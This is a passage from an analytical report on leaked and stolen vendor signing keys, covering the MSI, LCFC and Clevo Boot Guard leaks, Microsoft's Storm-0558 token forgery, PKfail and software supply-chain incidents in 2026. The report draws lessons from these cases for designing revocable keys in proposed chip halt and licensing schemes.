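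Supermicro, a server manufacturer, said on 9 May that its review so far had found none of its products affected, but in July Binarly named it among the many vendors hit by the MSI leak. In 2025 Matrosov and Pagani attributed the four Boot Guard keys from the MSI leak to MSI devices only, and counted 14 devices with the Intel OEM key. They listed Supermicro under a different leak, from 2022. On this evidence, Supermicro's denial was probably right about the MSI keys, and the MSI leak did limited damage to other vendors rather than breaking Boot Guard across the industry.

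### The Lenovo-linked leak of 2022

In October 2022 a GitHub user called LCFCASD published 6 GB of material on firmware for Alder Lake, Intel's 12th generation of processors. It contained Intel's reference code, the version that the firmware company Insyde had built on it, and Lenovo's adaptation. LCFC makes computers for Lenovo. It is still unclear whether the upload was deliberate.

The files included Boot Guard private keys for both levels of the chain. Binarly first counted eight, a root key and a policy key for each of four product lines. Matrosov and Pagani later reported five, plus a key for a sensor component. In November 2022 Binarly searched Lenovo's published firmware for the matching public keys and found none. A setting in the files suggested that the keys were for test builds, and Binarly wrote that "most likely we will never see such devices in the wild".

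By July 2023 Binarly had found them, and the total for this leak eventually reached 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel itself. Binarly had never seen two companies use the same Boot Guard key, and suspected that Intel was generating keys for its customers. It later stated more firmly, in a document on firmware security, that Intel had distributed private keys in its reference code and that several manufacturers had used them in production. If so, Intel's reply to the MSI leak described how manufacturers were supposed to get their keys, but some had got them another way.

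This makes it hard to establish which products a leaked key affects. The 2022 keys looked harmless for months because Binarly could search only the firmware it had, and nobody outside the companies knew who else had copied the reference code. Other test keys have reached finished products the same way, including the Secure Boot keys in the PKfail case.

Binarly also noticed that Lenovo had weakened the chain before any leak by using the same key as both the root key and the policy key on computers in its ThinkCentre and IdeaCentre series. A leak of the policy key would therefore expose the root key, and Lenovo would lose the only kind of recovery that Boot Guard allows.

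### The Clevo keys of 2025

The next leak came from Clevo, a Taiwanese company that builds laptops and firmware that other brands sell under their own names. Clevo itself gave out a firmware update package of about 400 MB that contained user manuals, internal tools and the private keys for both manifests. Someone pointed this out on a hobbyist forum, and a security researcher, Thierry Laurion, told Binarly, which published Pagani (2025), *Clevo Boot Guard Keys Leaked in Update Package*, on 20 March.

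One of the files was a program named BootGuardKey.exe. Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025) shows that the private keys inside it match the public keys in 15 published firmware files. Twelve are for Gigabyte laptops, one is for an XPG laptop, and two have only a generic name. The most recent file dated from February 2025, a few weeks before the discovery.

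The response was slow. CERT Coordination Center's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025), a notice from a US clearing house for security flaws, appeared on 13 October. By then Clevo had reportedly withdrawn the package but had not announced any remedy. The notice lists seven companies and groups as "not affected" and 18 as "unknown". The 18 include Clevo and Gigabyte, although Binarly had already found the keys in Gigabyte's firmware.

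No remedy could have been complete, because the fingerprints on computers already sold are permanent. Matrosov and Pagani searched their firmware collection again in 2025 and found files released that year that still relied on Boot Guard keys from the earlier leaks, even excluding the Clevo ones.

A hardware security module would have prevented the accident at Clevo and kept Money Message from copying MSI's keys. In an October 2025 talk, Matrosov and Pagani told firmware developers that companies still stored private keys unencrypted or behind easily guessed passwords, and urged them to use such modules.

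### What a thief still needs, and whether anyone has used the keys

An attacker with a leaked Boot Guard key still needs a way to write to the target computer's flash chip. CERT Coordination Center says this could happen through physical access or a privileged software update mechanism. An attacker working through software usually needs administrator rights first, and then must either use the update tools or find a flaw in the protection that normally keeps programs from writing to the chip.

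In 2023, Bud Broomhead of the security company Viakoo told Dark Reading that the threat was relatively low because of the number of steps involved. But John Bambenek of Netenrich expected a long tail of incidents for years, since few people ever update their firmware.

Broomhead's view has held up better so far. No attack using any of these Boot Guard keys has been publicly reported. The Dutch NCSC had seen no misuse when it published its government advisory, *Firmware and Intel Boot Guard keys leaked in ransomware attack on MSI* (2023), on 10 May, according to Computable. Tenable's *CVE-2025-11577* (2025) rates the severity of the Clevo leak at 7.6 out of 10, but the accompanying forecast puts the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days at 0.017 percent, or roughly one in 6,000.

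Two searches of MSI's official downloads also found no evidence of malicious implants. Eclypsium (2023) had examined 230,000 firmware files by 21 April 2023, and Binarly reached the same conclusion in July. These searches could only show whether the intruders had tampered with the updates MSI was offering. Someone with a stolen key would more likely put forged firmware directly on a chosen victim's computer, where it would run beneath the antivirus software and pass every signature check. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence against widespread abuse but much weaker evidence against a few careful operations. Skilled attackers have used malware that loads before the operating system in other cases, such as CosmicStrand and BlackLotus.

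By contrast, malware signed with the Nvidia certificates appeared within a day. Criminals could apply those certificates to malware they already had. Using a Boot Guard key requires building working firmware for each model and getting it into the flash chip, and ordinary criminals have easier ways to make money.

An attacker can stop a computer without the key. Anyone who can write to the flash chip can fill it with random data, and the machine won't start again until someone restores the firmware. The stolen key adds the ability to run altered firmware without the owner noticing. The three leaks are therefore a poor guide to how often people would attempt an unauthorised halt, but a much better guide to what happens to a key that nobody can revoke.

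### A halt key with its public half in silicon

If the public half of a halt key were stored in a chip's fuses, or in permanent memory as in some proposed off-switches, a leak of the private half would force the halting authority, like MSI, to keep using the same key as the thief for as long as the chips were in service.

A leaked halt key would have worse consequences than a leaked Boot Guard key. A computer whose Boot Guard key has leaked loses a protection but keeps working, whereas anyone with a stolen halt key could order a chip to stop. If that order could be sent over a network, the attacker would not need access to the chip's flash memory. The need for such access has probably been the main obstacle to using the leaked Boot Guard keys. Under a usage licence, the thief could keep signing permissions indefinitely.

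Boot Guard's two levels of keys suggest a partial answer. The fingerprint fused into the chips could belong to a root key that the authority used only to approve a working key, perhaps once every few years. The working key would sign the daily orders or licences. If it leaked, the authority could replace it, provided that the chips refused the old approval. MSI, LCFC and Clevo all had this arrangement but lost both keys at once, because the root key was stored where it could be copied along with the developers' files. Since the root key would rarely be needed, it could stay offline in a hardware security module, and each use could require approval from a quorum of separate organisations.

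The authority could also limit the damage by giving each product line or customer a different root key. Binarly counted 72 root keys on Lenovo's computers since 2015, whereas four Boot Guard keys covered 116 MSI products. Matrosov and Pagani, discussing Secure Boot keys, note that a company with many keys has more trouble tracking and guarding them, while a company with few has to update every device when one leaks. No update can replace a fused key, which strengthens the argument for many keys.

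Petrie's licensing design keeps the regulator's key in updatable firmware, but this only moves the problem to the vendor's root key, which is still fixed in the chip. The H100's key revocation may put Nvidia in a better position than MSI, but if a root key were stolen, revocation would help only if the chip already held a second root key to trust instead.

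## Case report: the Microsoft signing key used by Storm-0558 in 2023

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft signing key to make their own login tokens and read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft called the group Storm-0558 until August 2024 and now calls it Antique Typhoon. The group used the key for at least six weeks, whereas no attack with the leaked MSI keys has come to light. Microsoft learned of the intrusion from a customer and has not publicly established how the hackers obtained the key.

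The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of US officials and private-sector security specialists that examined serious cyber incidents. It gathered information from 20 organisations, and Microsoft cooperated fully, but much of the technical detail comes from what Microsoft told the Board.

### How a signed token replaces a password

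When someone logs in to a cloud service, an identity system checks the password once, perhaps along with a second proof such as a code on a phone. It then gives the person's browser a token, a short, digitally signed piece of data that names the user. The browser sends this token with later requests, so the mail service never receives the password. The mail service checks the signature against a public key that the identity system publishes and, if the signature is valid, opens the mailbox of the user named in the token.

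The mail service therefore treats a valid signature as proof that a login took place. Someone who has the private key can write a token for any user, sign it, and skip the login, including the second proof of identity. Microsoft (2023) calls this token forgery. Changing the password does not stop it, because the thief never needed the password. Yet Microsoft's first message to one victim, Congressman Don Bacon, only prompted him to change his password.

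### How a consumer key opened business mailboxes

Microsoft runs one identity system for consumers, such as people with a Hotmail address, and another for businesses and governments, now called Entra ID (formerly Azure Active Directory). Each has its own signing keys. The stolen key dated from 2016 and belonged to the consumer system, so it should have worked only for private mailboxes.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how a consumer signing key came to work on enterprise accounts. In September 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys of its consumer and enterprise systems in one list, for customers who wanted applications that accepted both kinds of account. A program that uses this list has to check that the signature is valid and that the key belongs to the right system for the account. Microsoft's documentation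 described the second check, but its software library performed only the first. When the mail developers switched to the shared list in 2022, they assumed that the library did both and added no check of their own, so a token signed with a consumer key could then open a government mailbox.

A second flaw helped the intruders keep their access. After using a forged token to get into Outlook's web version, they could request a token for Exchange Online, Microsoft's business email service, and then exchange it for a new one. Their scripts used these tokens to download messages and attachments.

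The Board concluded that the key and the validation flaw together gave access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. Wiz, a cloud security company, found that the key could also sign tokens for many other types of application, and the Board agreed that the group could have used it against some of these applications. Microsoft told the Board that its logs and its tracking of the group showed intrusions only into email.

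### What the intruders took

The group broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 personal accounts connected with them, at least 391 of which were in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, R. Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China, and Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's senior official for East Asia. Four foreign government bodies were also victims. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, where investigators eventually found 13 affected accounts. Many of these accounts belonged to people preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing that June.

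The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The earliest activity Microsoft could find dates from mid-May 2023, but Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun earlier.

### A customer noticed first

The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June, when its security staff saw unusual access to its mail systems. The next day a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule used the MailItemsAccessed log, which records access to mailboxes. State had studied which applications normally opened its mail, so the rule could flag exceptions. It had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but the staff investigated anyway and called Microsoft the same day.

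Customers could see that log only if they paid for a premium licence, and few if any of the other victims had one. The Commerce Department had none and learned of its own breach from Microsoft a week after State's call. Microsoft first dated the theft of data to 21 June, but logs later showed that the intruders had had access since 6 June. Commerce could not check the earlier period itself, because Microsoft had not collected those records for customers without the licence. The Board recommended that cloud companies include such logs in the basic service. It added that buying the log would not have been enough, since few organisations analysed it in any detail.

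For ten days after the alert, Microsoft wrongly assumed that the group was stealing genuine tokens from infected devices. Following Microsoft's initial advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices. On 26 June Microsoft's analysts found that the tokens did not match any that its identity system had issued and were signed with a consumer key.

According to Microsoft, none of its systems signs business tokens with a consumer key, so every such token in its logs came from the intruders. Microsoft could therefore identify the victims with some confidence. If the group had stolen a business key instead, Microsoft would have had to compare each token with its own records of what it had issued.

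### Eleven days from the first report to the block

Once Microsoft understood what was happening, it moved quickly. It gives this sequence:

- On 26 June Outlook's web version stopped accepting the tokens that the group had been exchanging for new ones.
- On 27 June it stopped accepting tokens signed with the stolen key, which ended the group's access to business mail.
- On 29 June Microsoft finished replacing the key. It also revoked every other consumer signing key that had been valid at the time.
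- On 3 July it blocked the key for the affected consumer accounts, so that tokens issued earlier would stop working there too.

The Board's timeline dates Microsoft's invalidation of the key to 24 June, but the same report dates Microsoft's discovery of the misuse to 26 June. Microsoft's own dates fit the other events better. By those dates, Microsoft blocked the attack on business accounts 11 days after the State Department's call and about one day after discovering the forged tokens. Full cleanup took another week.

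Microsoft could do this without its customers' help because it ran both the system that issued tokens and the mail service that checked them. A chipmaker whose products sit in other companies' buildings does not have that advantage. Besides dealing with the key, Microsoft had to clear stored data in other systems and block tokens that it had already accepted. Replacing a key would not be enough with Petrie's usage licences either, because a chip that had already added a forged licence to its meter would keep running until it used up the allowance, even if the regulator replaced its key the same day.

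### Why a key from 2016 still worked

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. The consumer identity system was more than 20 years old, and staff replaced its keys by hand and infrequently. Microsoft had automated key replacement in its business system and intended to do the same in the consumer system, but had not yet done so.

Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether in 2021, after a manual key change led to a major cloud outage. The responsible teams had no automatic alerts about the age of active keys. The Board also reports that unforeseen difficulties in hardening the consumer key systems delayed the key's removal. The key stayed valid for more than two years after its planned retirement.

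The Board does not say which outage prompted the decision. It may have been the one on 15 and 16 March 2021, when a key rotation fault took down Teams, Exchange Online and other services for more than 14 hours, according to PortSwigger's *Microsoft blames crypto key rotation mishap for outages*. The month matches, but the mechanism matches less well. The Board describes a manual process, whereas Windows Central's *Microsoft explains why Teams, Xbox Live, and Office 365 went down* quotes Microsoft's preliminary finding that the trouble arose in an automated system for removing old keys from Azure Active Directory. The Board may have meant a different outage or described this one loosely.

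As with the Nvidia certificates, an expiry date did not prevent misuse of the stolen key. Wiz reported that the matching certificate had expired in 2021, and Feisty Duck's *Microsoft's Compromised Private Key* said it was unclear why the key still worked two years later.

The Board called the decision to stop rotation a troubling example of how Microsoft weighed security risks. The decision is understandable, though, because a failed rotation locks out customers immediately and the blame is clear, while an old key causes no visible trouble until someone steals it. The operators of a halt key would face the same choice with more at stake. If a regulator replaced its licence-signing key and some chips did not receive the new public key in time, those chips would reject the next licence and stop without any attack. After one such accident, data-centre owners would press the regulator to stop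 replacing the key. Letting chips accept both the old and new keys for a while could reduce the danger. An alarm for old keys, which Microsoft lacked, would also help.

### What other cloud companies did

The Board asked the large American cloud companies how they protected their login systems. Several had rebuilt theirs after Operation Aurora, a Chinese hacking campaign in 2009 that hit Google and more than two dozen other companies. The table compares the controls the Board recommended with what Microsoft had in place in 2023.

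| Control | Microsoft in 2023 | Companies the Board describes as using it |
|---|---|---|
| Record every token issued and check new requests against the record | Accepted tokens that it had never issued | Google, as far as possible |
| Replace signing keys automatically and often | Had stopped replacing consumer keys in 2021 | Google, where possible |
| Give each customer separate keys | One key covered all consumers and, through the flaw, businesses | Amazon Web Services, Oracle |
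| Tie each signature to a particular request | Used tokens that worked for anyone holding them | Amazon Web Services, Oracle |
| Hide private data in tokens so that forgeries stand out | Had no alert for tokens that departed from its own way of making them | Some providers, not named |
| Keep keys in isolated systems, such as hardware security modules | Protected the consumer key insufficiently | Not named |

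The Board judged these controls feasible because at least one major company used each of them. It did not find that any company used them all. The descriptions of the controls come from the companies themselves, and the Board does not report testing them.

Of these controls, separate keys for each customer, as with Boot Guard's root keys, would help a halt scheme most directly. Recording every signature is harder to apply to a halt scheme. The Board noted that it does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's logins, because they cannot consult the company's database. A chip that checks licences offline has the same limitation. The authority could still detect forgeries afterwards by collecting used licences from chips and looking for any that it had never signed.

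Tying signatures to particular requests would do little against a stolen key. Each of Petrie's licences is already tied to one chip, but someone with the key can fill in whatever identity and serial number that chip expects.

### 46 hypotheses and no established cause

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 got the key, ranging from an insider stealing it when Microsoft created it to an adversary breaking the cryptography with a quantum computer. For each one, a team tried to establish how the theft had occurred, and to prove that it could no longer happen the same way and that Microsoft would detect it today. Nine months after the discovery, this work was still under way.

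In September 2023 Microsoft published an apparent explanation of how Storm-0558 had obtained the key. A consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of the crashed program's memory, known as a crash dump. Crash dumps are supposed to leave out secrets, but Microsoft said a timing error had left the key in this one. Staff then moved the file from the isolated production network to a debugging area on the corporate network, where scanning tools did not detect the key. Storm-0558 later broke into the account of an engineer who had access to the debugging area. Microsoft had no logs of the theft and described this as the most probable route.

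Soon after publishing, Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump with the key in it. It told the Board this in November 2023 but did not correct the public account until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. In the correction, Microsoft also said that the timing error had affected whether the file could leave the secure network, not whether the key was in it. The original text had implied that moving such files was standard practice, but Microsoft now said that it was not and that the rules at the time had only not prohibited it.

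Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still a similar one, that operational errors let the key out and the group obtained it through the engineer's account. The Board accepted that the 2021 break-in happened. The group had infected the engineer's device before Microsoft bought his employer, Affirmed Networks, in 2020. Microsoft then gave him corporate credentials, and between April and August 2021 the group used a captured token to enter Microsoft's network as him and search internal documents for information about identity systems. But no direct evidence links this intrusion to the key. Microsoft connects the two mainly because it knows of no other time the group got into its network.

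The Board reported that Microsoft no longer considered the crash dump theory more probable than its others. It also objected to Microsoft's early view that the errors in the September blog post were "not material". A company that doesn't know how a key was stolen cannot be sure that it has fixed the weakness, or that no other keys were stolen the same way. The Board listed the possible theft of further keys and sensitive data as an unresolved question. A regulator that didn't know how its halt key was stolen could not be sure that the replacement key was safe.

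### Moving the signing keys into hardware

Microsoft has since changed how it protects the keys several times. During the cleanup in June 2023, it moved the consumer keys into the store that already held its business keys. In May 2024, Microsoft (2024) matched its commitments to the Board's recommendations, promising to rotate keys quickly and automatically, protect them with hardware, and divide them more finely so that each would cover less.

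In September 2024 Microsoft announced that it had moved the access-token signing keys of both systems into hardware security modules, with automatic rotation. The *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024), from the company's Secure Future Initiative security programme, adds that Microsoft now keeps identity audit logs for two years, which covers the life of its current signing keys. The Board had asked for records covering a key's whole active life and at least two years after its expiry, which is only slightly longer when keys are rotated frequently.

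Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) describes the next step, which was to protect the computers that ask the modules for signatures. By April 2025 Microsoft had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, whose memory stays encrypted while they run so that other software on the same server cannot read it. It was also moving the business service, and later reported that about 95 percent of that service's signing machines had moved. Microsoft also says its standard software now checks more than 94 percent of Entra ID security tokens within the company. This directly addresses the validation flaw, because the mail developers had relied on a library that left out a check.

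Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three of the programme's objectives have reached their target state, but its summary does not say whether protecting signing keys is one of them. All these figures come from Microsoft. They are plausible, and the company has strong reasons to prevent another theft, but they describe defences against a theft that it still cannot reconstruct. In April 2025 Microsoft wrote that the changes help against the attack routes "we suspect the actor used".

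Storing the key in secure hardware might have prevented the theft if the key was stolen in a file, as Microsoft suspects, but it would not have made the mail service check the key's scope. Preventing the theft or checking the scope would have kept the group out of the State Department's mail.

### RSA's stolen secrets in 2011

The Board reports that industry links Storm-0558 to an earlier theft from a security vendor. In 2011 intruders broke into RSA, the American company behind SecurID, a login system with tens of millions of users, and stole secret numbers used to generate its login codes. A SecurID device shows a new code about once a minute, calculated from the time and a secret number stored in the device. A server with the same number repeats the calculation to check the code.

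A thief who has the right secret can produce the same codes as a customer's device, but usually also needs the user's name and PIN. Press reports in 2011 connected the stolen RSA data with an attempted intrusion at Lockheed Martin, an American arms maker that used SecurID. In that case the attackers stole from the vendor to reach its customers, as Storm-0558 did with Microsoft twelve years later.

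The evidence that Storm-0558 was also behind Operation Aurora and the RSA theft is weaker than the evidence that it carried out the 2023 attack. Google's threat analysts linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind the two earlier attacks, but a shared member or supplier could explain that link even if the groups were not one continuous organisation. Still, the methods are similar. The Aurora intruders looked for login source code, the engineers who wrote it, and the places where companies kept the keys to their login cookies, small files that work much like tokens. The Board counted both earlier attacks as warnings that Microsoft should have acted on.

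Unlike a signature scheme, SecurID requires the checking server to know the secret, so there are at least two places to steal it from. A chip that checks signed halt commands needs only the public key, which cannot be used to sign them. A halt function that used shared secrets instead, perhaps to save space on the chip, would have the same weakness as SecurID.

### Patience, restraint and luck

Storm-0558 could have read almost any business mailbox that Microsoft hosted, but chose only 22 organisations. Microsoft believes the group limited itself after weighing the value of the information against the risk of discovery. The group sometimes used servers near its targets, probably to blend in with normal traffic. When Microsoft blocked the forged tokens, the group almost immediately tried phishing to get back into the same mailboxes.

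The group may also have kept the key for a long time. If it took the key during the 2021 intrusion, at least 21 months passed before the first known use. Patience may not explain all of the delay, because the mail developers introduced the validation flaw only in 2022. In 2021 the key would have worked for consumer mail but not for government mail, so the group may have simply held a moderately useful key until Microsoft's error made it far more powerful. Microsoft doesn't know when the group found out that the key worked on business accounts and speculates that it did so by trial and error.

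A stolen firmware-signing key could become more useful in the same way. If the vendor later added a licence meter to its chips' firmware, someone with a key stolen years earlier could use it to remove the meter. An authority planning a halt function would have to consider past thefts as well as future ones, and perhaps start with new keys.

The Storm-0558 case is the strongest precedent for the use of a stolen key to block a halt. A state that had a regulator's licence-signing key could secretly sign permissions for its own smuggled chips for years, much as Storm-0558 signed tokens, and would have good reason to use the key sparingly. The regulator might not notice unless someone inspected the chips or, like the State Department, kept a record of normal use.

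Spying with a stolen key is useful only while it stays secret. Using one to halt a data centre would draw attention within minutes, and the key would probably lose its value soon afterwards, so a government might save it for a crisis. The Storm-0558 case offers no evidence either way about whether a government would then use the key, because Microsoft found that the group only read and copied email. The only outage was one Microsoft caused while changing its own keys.

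## How often vendor keys are exposed and how long they stay trusted

Three thefts, from Nvidia, MSI and Microsoft, are too few to show how often vendors lose control of a key. Researchers have come closest to a count for the platform keys in PC firmware, because they can search manufacturers' published files for public keys, as they did after the MSI leak. For code-signing certificates, they have to start from malware that has already been detected. For most other keys, the only record is of incidents that companies or investigators chose to disclose.

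### PKfail: test keys in finished computers

Secure Boot uses a hierarchy of keys to check the software that starts a PC's operating system. The computer stores a list of the keys and files it will accept, called db, and a list of those it must refuse, called dbx. Changing either list requires a key exchange key (KEK), and changing the KEKs requires the platform key, whose private half should never leave the computer's manufacturer. A thief who has that private half, plus administrator rights on a computer, can add a KEK, use it to put a new key on the accepted list, and then run malware before the operating system loads.

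AMI, one of the main suppliers of PC firmware, gave manufacturers test platform keys to try out its code. The certificates were named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK", and manufacturers should have replaced these keys with their own before selling any products. In 2024, while adding Secure Boot checks to its scanning software, Binarly noticed that many had not. It called the problem PKfail.

Matrosov and Pagani's *PKfail* describes a search of 80,000 firmware images, the files that manufacturers offer for updating their products, from every major manufacturer over more than ten years. Ten percent of the images contained a non-production (test) platform key, as did 8 percent of those from the most recent four years. Binarly found 22 such keys. In their later review, Matrosov and Pagani list five of them individually. The oldest first appeared in firmware from May 2012, and two were still in firmware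 from June 2024. Each of the five was in 157 to 483 products, and together they reached nine manufacturers, including Dell, HP, Lenovo and Supermicro. These are counts of files and models, so they do not give the number of computers in use with a test key.

A test key is a poor secret even if nobody steals it, because every company that receives the sample code may have the private half. One of AMI's keys also became public. *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2024) quotes a press report that someone working for several manufacturers had put it on GitHub in a file protected by a four-character password. The upload happened in December 2022 according to the press report and in January 2023 according to Binarly. The owner deleted the files in May 2023, and AMI had the remaining copies on GitHub taken down on 6 June. By then the Internet Archive also had a copy.

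Computers that trusted the key still trusted it after the takedown, and manufacturers were still releasing firmware with it a year later. The press report gave a total of more than 200 affected models from five manufacturers. Binarly's 2025 list has 364 products for the key whose dates match the leaked one, presumably because Binarly had examined more firmware by then.

Binarly informed the CERT Coordination Center in April 2024 and went public that July. It also opened a website where anyone could upload firmware for checking. By spring 2025 people had submitted 12,662 images, and 1,258 of them, or 9.9 percent, had an untrusted key. This is not a random sample, because people who suspect a problem are more likely to upload a file, but the rate is close to the one in Binarly's own collection. The affected devices included cash machines, games consoles and voting machines.

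Publicity seems to have kept the mistake out of new products. When Matrosov and Pagani gave their talk in 2025, Binarly had found no affected firmware from that year. A public vulnerability entry had described the same mistake nine years earlier, in 2016.

Two similar cases involve hardware found in data centres:

- Supermicro signed part of the firmware for its servers' management controllers, the small computers that let administrators run a server remotely, with a test key. The key has not leaked. Supermicro rejected Binarly's report, and the key was still in its latest firmware in 2025.
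- Google researchers found that AMD had protected the microcode of its processors, the instructions that control their most basic operations, with an example key printed in a public US standards document. AMD reused it from its Zen 1 processors until at least Zen 4, and the researchers could write microcode updates that the processors accepted.

People could get AMD's key without breaking into anything. A halt scheme would be open to the same mistake if its designer gave chipmakers sample firmware containing a working test key. Some chips would then accept commands signed with the test key, even if the regulator guarded the real key perfectly.

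### Malware with valid signatures

A valid signature on malware does not prove that anyone stole a key. MITRE ATT&CK's *Subvert Trust Controls* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, notes that attackers may create, acquire or steal the certificates they use. For example, a criminal can apply for a certificate in the name of a real company that has never published software.

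The best-known academic attempt to separate these routes is *Certified Malware* (2017), by Doowon Kim, Bum Jun Kwon and Tudor Dumitraș of the University of Maryland. They collected 325 signed malware samples, of which 189 had correct signatures, made with 111 different certificates. The other 136 had malformed signatures, often copied from genuine programs. The researchers took a certificate that had signed both malware and legitimate programs as a sign that somebody had stolen the key from an honest publisher, and most of the 111 fell into that group. Certificate authorities had revoked only 27 of the certificates when the paper appeared.

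The sample is small and starts from malware that antivirus companies had already recognised, so the study can show that theft was a common route among the cases that came to light, but not what share of publishers had lost a key. The method also works poorly for attacks on a vendor's own release process. SME Channels' *Kaspersky Uncovers Sophisticated Global Supply Chain Attack Hidden Inside Trusted Daemon Tools* describes one from April 2026, when attackers distributed altered installers for a popular disk utility through its developer's website. The files carried the developer's valid certificate, and the campaign reached computers in more than 100 countries. A customer could not tell from the files whether the attackers had copied the key or inserted their code before the company signed.

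### The 2026 record

Most of the keys known to have been at risk in 2026 could be accessed from the systems that companies use to write, build and release software. OpenAI replaced its certificate for Mac apps twice in two months. On 31 March an automated signing job downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a popular software library. OpenAI replaced the certificate even though its report, *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), concludes that the malware probably failed to copy it, partly because of the order in which the job ran its steps.

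In May a similar attack through another library, TanStack, infected two OpenAI employees' computers and copied credentials from source code repositories the employees could access. The repositories contained signing certificates, and OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) lists keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android as affected. OpenAI found no misuse of them. After the April incident it had begun introducing settings that would have blocked the malicious package, but the two computers did not have them yet.

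GitHub, which hosts much of the world's source code, found on 18 May that an employee had installed a poisoned extension for a code editor. The attacker claimed to have copied about 3,800 internal repositories, which GitHub said was roughly consistent with its own findings. On 26 May, GitHub announced in its *Investigation update* (2026) that it was replacing the key that signs updates for GitHub Enterprise Server, which customers run on their own machines. It described this as a precaution and did not say that the attacker had the key.

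The HashiCorp case may be more serious. HashiCorp makes Terraform, which companies use to set up their cloud systems, and Vault, which stores their passwords and keys. According to *Stolen HashiCorp release keys put Terraform and Vault users at risk*, by the security company Aikido, two of HashiCorp's automated accounts pushed malicious code to 12 of its repositories on 5 December. The code was designed to collect secrets from the build system, and credentials were taken from at least six of the repositories. Aikido thinks the stolen credentials include HashiCorp's release keys and the login for its signing service. Aikido had found no malicious release by 7 December. This is an outside analysis from the first two days, and HashiCorp's own investigation could change these findings.

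This was at least the third time HashiCorp's keys had been at risk through its build tools. Vumetric's *HashiCorp reveals exposure of private code-signing key after Codecov compromise* (2021) reports that a tampered script from a testing service exposed a signing key in early 2021. HashiCorp revoked the key, re-signed its downloads with a new one and found no evidence of misuse. In 2023 it replaced several more keys after a break-in at CircleCI, a build service, although it had found no unauthorised access to its own systems.

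Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Supply chain attack* (2026) attributes the break-in at the Russian software developer to BO Team, a group that usually destroys its victims' systems and boasts about it on Telegram. This time it did neither, but took over nearly the whole network, including the build system and the code-signing server, and planted backdoors so that it could return. Kaspersky inferred that the group was preparing to attack the developer's customers through its software. The Hacker News' *BO Team Exploits Log4Shell in VMware vCenter, Compromises Russian Firm's Code-Signing Server* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted months, that one step used a flaw publicly known since 2021, and that nobody has confirmed a malicious release. The developer noticed the intruders in June 2025, when administrators' computers logged connection attempts from accounts that had no reason to connect to them.

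Keystone makes hardware wallets, small devices that store the keys to their owners' cryptocurrency. Each wallet uses the stolen key, which is stored inside it, to prove to Keystone's website that it is genuine. An attacker got this key through a flaw in a data-monitoring tool that the website used, according to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026). Anyone with the key could make fake wallets that pass the check and steal whatever buyers put in them. Keystone cannot change the key in existing wallets because the factory writes it into memory that can be written only once. The company will destroy the 18,835 wallets it had not yet sold.

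Keystone discovered the intrusion on 20 October and says wallets delivered before then are genuine if they pass the check. But it has not said when the attacker first got in, so this advice depends on an unstated assumption that no counterfeits reached customers between the break-in and its discovery.

The location checks in the Chip Security Act would depend on a similar secret. A server that "pings" a chip has to verify that the right chip is responding, so each chip needs its own secret. If a whole product line shared one secret, as Keystone's wallets apparently did, a single theft would let smugglers fake the responses of every chip in the line.

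### How long the old key keeps working

The time it takes to retire an exposed key depends mostly on who has to act. The table compares several cases.

| Key | Who has to act | How long the old key stays usable |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft consumer key, 2023 | Microsoft | 11 days after the first report, for business mail |
| OpenAI Mac certificate, April 2026 | OpenAI and Apple, then users | 38 days after the exposure |
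| OpenAI Mac certificate, May 2026 | OpenAI and Apple, then users | 30 days after the announcement |
| HashiCorp Linux packaging key, 2023 | HashiCorp, then users | 91 days after the planned replacement |
| GitHub Enterprise Server key, 2026 | Each customer's administrators | Until they install the new key |
| Nvidia certificates, 2022 | Microsoft and each computer's owner | More than four years on some computers |
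| MSI Boot Guard keys, 2023 | Nobody can | For the life of the computer |
| Keystone verification key, 2026 | Nobody can | For the life of the wallet |

OpenAI deliberately delayed revoking the certificate, giving users about a month to update, because revocation could have blocked its genuine older apps too. It could wait because Macs also check for notarisation, a separate approval that Apple issues after scanning an app. OpenAI had worked with Apple to stop new notarisations under the old certificate, so by default a Mac would block a fake app even if its signature was valid. A halt scheme could similarly have chips require a second approval from another organisation, which could, on the day of a theft, stop approving anything signed with the stolen key.

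GitHub's customers have to install the new public key by running a script on their own servers. If an administrator misses the notice, the next update will fail because the server does not recognise the new signature. GitHub told customers to expect more frequent security updates in the coming months, so anyone slow to change the key could miss urgent fixes.

Expiry dates do little to shorten these periods. Binarly examined the certificates on an Intel component that checks part of a PC's firmware and found that 68 percent of them had expired. Binarly did not consider this a vulnerability, but the finding suggests that nobody was relying on the dates. A key's owner can also postpone the date. In March 2026 HashiCorp extended the life of the key that signs its downloads from April 2026 to March 2030, without changing the key or requiring customers to do anything (*HCSEC-2026-03*, 2026). If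 this is one of the keys that Aikido believes the attackers took, it would now remain valid for more than three years unless HashiCorp revokes it.

### Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates

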